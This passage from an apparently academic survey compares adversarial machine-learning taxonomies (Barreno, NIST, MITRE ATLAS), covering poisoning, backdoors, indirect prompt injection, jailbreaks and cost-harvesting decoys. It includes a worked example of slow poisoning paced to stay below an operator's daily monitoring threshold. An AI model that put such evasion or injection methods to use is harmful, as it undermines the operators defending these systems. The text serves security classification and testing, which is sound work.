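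Vassilev and colleagues also mix the 2006 and 2010 meanings of availability. They define an availability breakdown as disrupting other people's timely and reliable access to a system, which is close to the 2010 meaning. But their availability category includes an attack on detectors that protect industrial plants. These detectors retrain on data from the plant's operation, and an attacker who imitates faulty sensors can teach them to miss real attacks. The errors that matter are all false negatives, so this attack is an integrity violation under Barreno's 2010 definition. The category also includes attacks on centroid-based anomaly detectors, the kind that Kloft and Laskov studied, although these attacks usually aim to get a malicious input accepted.

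Even the Boiling Frog attack has no settled classification. The NIST report describes the defence from *ANTIDOTE* among the remedies for backdoors, but the attack's chaff contains no backdoor trigger.

### Planted documents and misuse

For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a capability called *resource control*, the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will read while it works. Blocker documents belong in this category because they are neither training data nor the attacker's own queries. When the planted text contains instructions for the model, the attack is an *indirect prompt injection*.

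They also add a fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's technical restrictions on the system, usually with a jailbreak. A user who persuades a chatbot to give forbidden instructions gets what they wanted from it without disrupting anyone else's service or stealing anyone's data, and any harm falls on people outside the system.

The separate category seems worthwhile, because stopping users from harming others through a system is a different job from protecting those users against outside attackers. One can still argue that integrity already covers it. A restricted ability is arguably one of the assets that Barreno's integrity goal protects, and most jailbreaks fit NIST's definition of an integrity violation, in which the system fails its intended objectives and produces output that serves the attacker. The NIST report is also inconsistent, since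 its glossary limits "jailbreak" to attacks by the system's own user, while its main text also lists jailbreaking among the integrity attacks that third parties carry out through planted text.

Because the report separates predictive from generative systems, it gives similar attacks different names. It calls an input that makes a classifier do extra work an "energy-latency attack", but calls planted text that makes a chatbot do extra work a "time-consuming background task". A safety filter such as Llama Guard could belong in either category, because it is a language model that does a classifier's job.

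According to NIST, the 2025 edition restructured the generative part of the January 2024 guidelines and added an index of attacks. The index lists "supply chain attacks" beside availability, integrity and privacy, although a supply chain is a route into a system, not a goal. It also lists backdoors in generative models under integrity and privacy but not under availability, where the gibberish backdoor would belong. That omission may be a mistake, because NIST has warned on the report's web page since June 2025 of an error on the index page containing this list. The March 2025 edition was still current in early December 2026.

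### How ATLAS lists denial of service

MITRE organises ATLAS by *tactics*, which are an attacker's aims at different points in an operation, and *techniques*, which are ways of achieving them. It divides denial of service and the slow erosion of a model among several techniques.

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker does | Closest match in Barreno's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of AI Service | Floods the system, or sends inputs that need heavy computation | Exploratory availability |
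| Cost Harvesting | Drives up the victim's bill with many queries or expensive ones | Exploratory availability, if capacity runs out |
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Causes so many detections that analysts waste time on them | Exploratory availability |
| Erode AI Model Integrity | Degrades performance until people lose confidence in the system | Availability in the 2006 sense |
| Erode Dataset Integrity | Corrupts part of a dataset so that people trust it less and waste effort on corrections | Causative availability, roughly |

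The fourth entry comes closest to an attack that forces a defender to switch a model off. MITRE describes the victim wasting time and money on repairs while staff do the model's work by hand. The entry has "integrity" in its name, but the victim mainly loses a usable system. The fifth entry, *Erode Dataset Integrity*, describes a similar loss of trust in the data.

Often only the attacker's intent separates Cost Harvesting from Denial of AI Service. A planted decoy that makes a model reason for thousands of extra tokens is Cost Harvesting if the attacker wants to raise the bill, and Denial of AI Service if the attacker wants to slow other users down. The server's logs would look the same in both cases. MITRE acknowledges that Cost Harvesting can also make a service unavailable.

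### Old and new terms

The table matches Barreno's terms with those of Biggio and Roli, Vassilev and colleagues and MITRE. Some matches are only approximate.

| Original term | 2018 survey | NIST report | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative attack | Causative, or poisoning | Training-time attack, or poisoning | Training Data Poisoning; Poison AI Model |
| Exploratory attack | Exploratory, or evasion | Deployment-time or inference-time attack | Several, including Evade AI Model and LLM Prompt Injection |
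| Integrity violation | Integrity violation | Integrity violation | Evade AI Model, among others |
| Availability violation | Availability violation | Availability breakdown | The five entries in the previous table |
| Privacy violation (added in 2011) | Privacy violation | Privacy compromise | Exfiltration via AI Inference API, among others |
| Targeted or indiscriminate | Attack specificity | Only in the names of some attacks | No field |
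| Probing | Black-box queries | Query access | AI Model Inference API Access |
| No term | Error specificity | Targeted or untargeted evasion | No field |
| No term | No term | Misuse enablement | LLM Jailbreak |

"Exploratory" and "evasion" differ slightly in meaning. Someone who only sends queries to find a decision boundary has explored the classifier but not yet evaded it. The NIST terms avoid this problem by grouping evasion with privacy attacks and other attacks on a deployed model.

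"Targeted" is the word most likely to mislead. Barreno uses it for an attack on a particular input, but many papers on image recognition use it for an attack that aims at a particular wrong class. Biggio and Roli warn against this second use and introduced their own term to avoid it. The NIST report, whose stated purpose includes standardising the vocabulary, uses the word in both senses. It calls evasion targeted when the attacker chooses which wrong class the model outputs, and poisoning targeted when the attacker chooses which inputs to affect.

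Other terms have also changed meaning. In the Boiling Frog attack, chaff trains a detector not to raise alarms, whereas in ATLAS it makes a detector raise too many. Papernot and colleagues call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has some information about the model or its training data, but Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for full knowledge.

### What a time horizon would add

Two attacks can match on all of these dimensions and still differ in duration. Under the average-out rule, an attacker needs 2,000 attack points to move the spherical detector in the poisoning calculations by two radii, if no other data arrive. One attacker could send all 2,000 in a day, while another sends the same points in the same order at 20 a day for 100 days.

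Both attacks are causative, targeted integrity violations. The attackers have the same knowledge, control the same number of points and leave the detector in the same state. But if the operator investigates whenever the centre moves more than 0.1 radii in a day, the fast attacker triggers an investigation after about 100 points. The slow attacker never does, because he moves the centre only 0.02 radii a day.

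None of the current schemes separates these two attacks. Papernot and colleagues mention attackers who can "slowly alter the model" while it is running, but do not make duration a category. Neither Biggio and Roli nor Vassilev and colleagues include duration among their dimensions. In ATLAS, both attacks would be Training Data Poisoning. The ATLAS entry on eroding a model's integrity includes "over time", but it concerns lost confidence in a system, and ATLAS entries have no field for duration.

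An analyst who used the attacker's share of the data to tell the two attacks apart would still have to record time, because the share depends on the period it covers. If legitimate users send 1,900 points a day, the fast attacker supplies 51% of the data on the day of the attack, and the slow attacker supplies about 1% every day. Over the whole 100 days, each supplies about 1%.

The axis would also need a unit, and a useful entry would probably give both the number of retrainings and the calendar time. For a detector that retrains in batches, the number of retrainings determines whether an attack is possible. Calendar time matters more for questions such as how long to keep old copies of a model, or how long an attacker must keep a set of fake accounts.

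How long an attack takes is also different from how long its effects last. ATLAS has a tactic called Persistence for keeping a foothold in a system, for example through poisoned training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by sending it updates, most backdoors fade if the attacker's devices stop taking part regularly. An attacker may therefore plant a backdoor in a few rounds of training but have to keep sending updates for months to maintain it.

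### Short schemes and long catalogues

The best argument for a small scheme is that it has room for attacks nobody has carried out yet. In 2010 the exploratory availability cells held little besides hypothetical examples, and researchers have since filled them with sponge examples, reasoning decoys and optimised jamming. A catalogue of known techniques would not have shown that gap. A small scheme also changes slowly and is well suited to mathematical analysis, as Barreno's games show.

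The classification's weakness is that it can put attacks that need entirely different defenses in the same cell. A reasoning puzzle and a radio jammer are both exploratory attacks on availability, but an output cap limits the damage only from the puzzle. The classification also left out some of attackers' goals. Huang and colleagues later added privacy, and NIST added misuse.

Catalogues are better for daily work than broad categories such as "exploratory integrity", which don't specify an attack to test. Vassilev's reasons for the NIST index include precise references to attacks and defences, products that check compliance, and university teaching. MITRE (2026) describes turning ATLAS entries into rehearsed attacks. The first scenarios included prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that lets testers swap in different models. MITRE plans to connect the scenarios to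 Caldera, its tool for simulating attackers.

The drawback is that MITRE's list needs constant upkeep. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes list 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for September 2025. As a list grows, more of its entries overlap, and its length reflects what people have reported as well as what attackers can do.

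A security team can use a short classification scheme to find gaps in its testing against a longer list such as ATLAS. It could label each ATLAS technique it has tested by influence, violation, specificity and duration, then look for combinations it has not tested. A team that had tested only one-day poisoning attacks would see that it had not tested slow ones.
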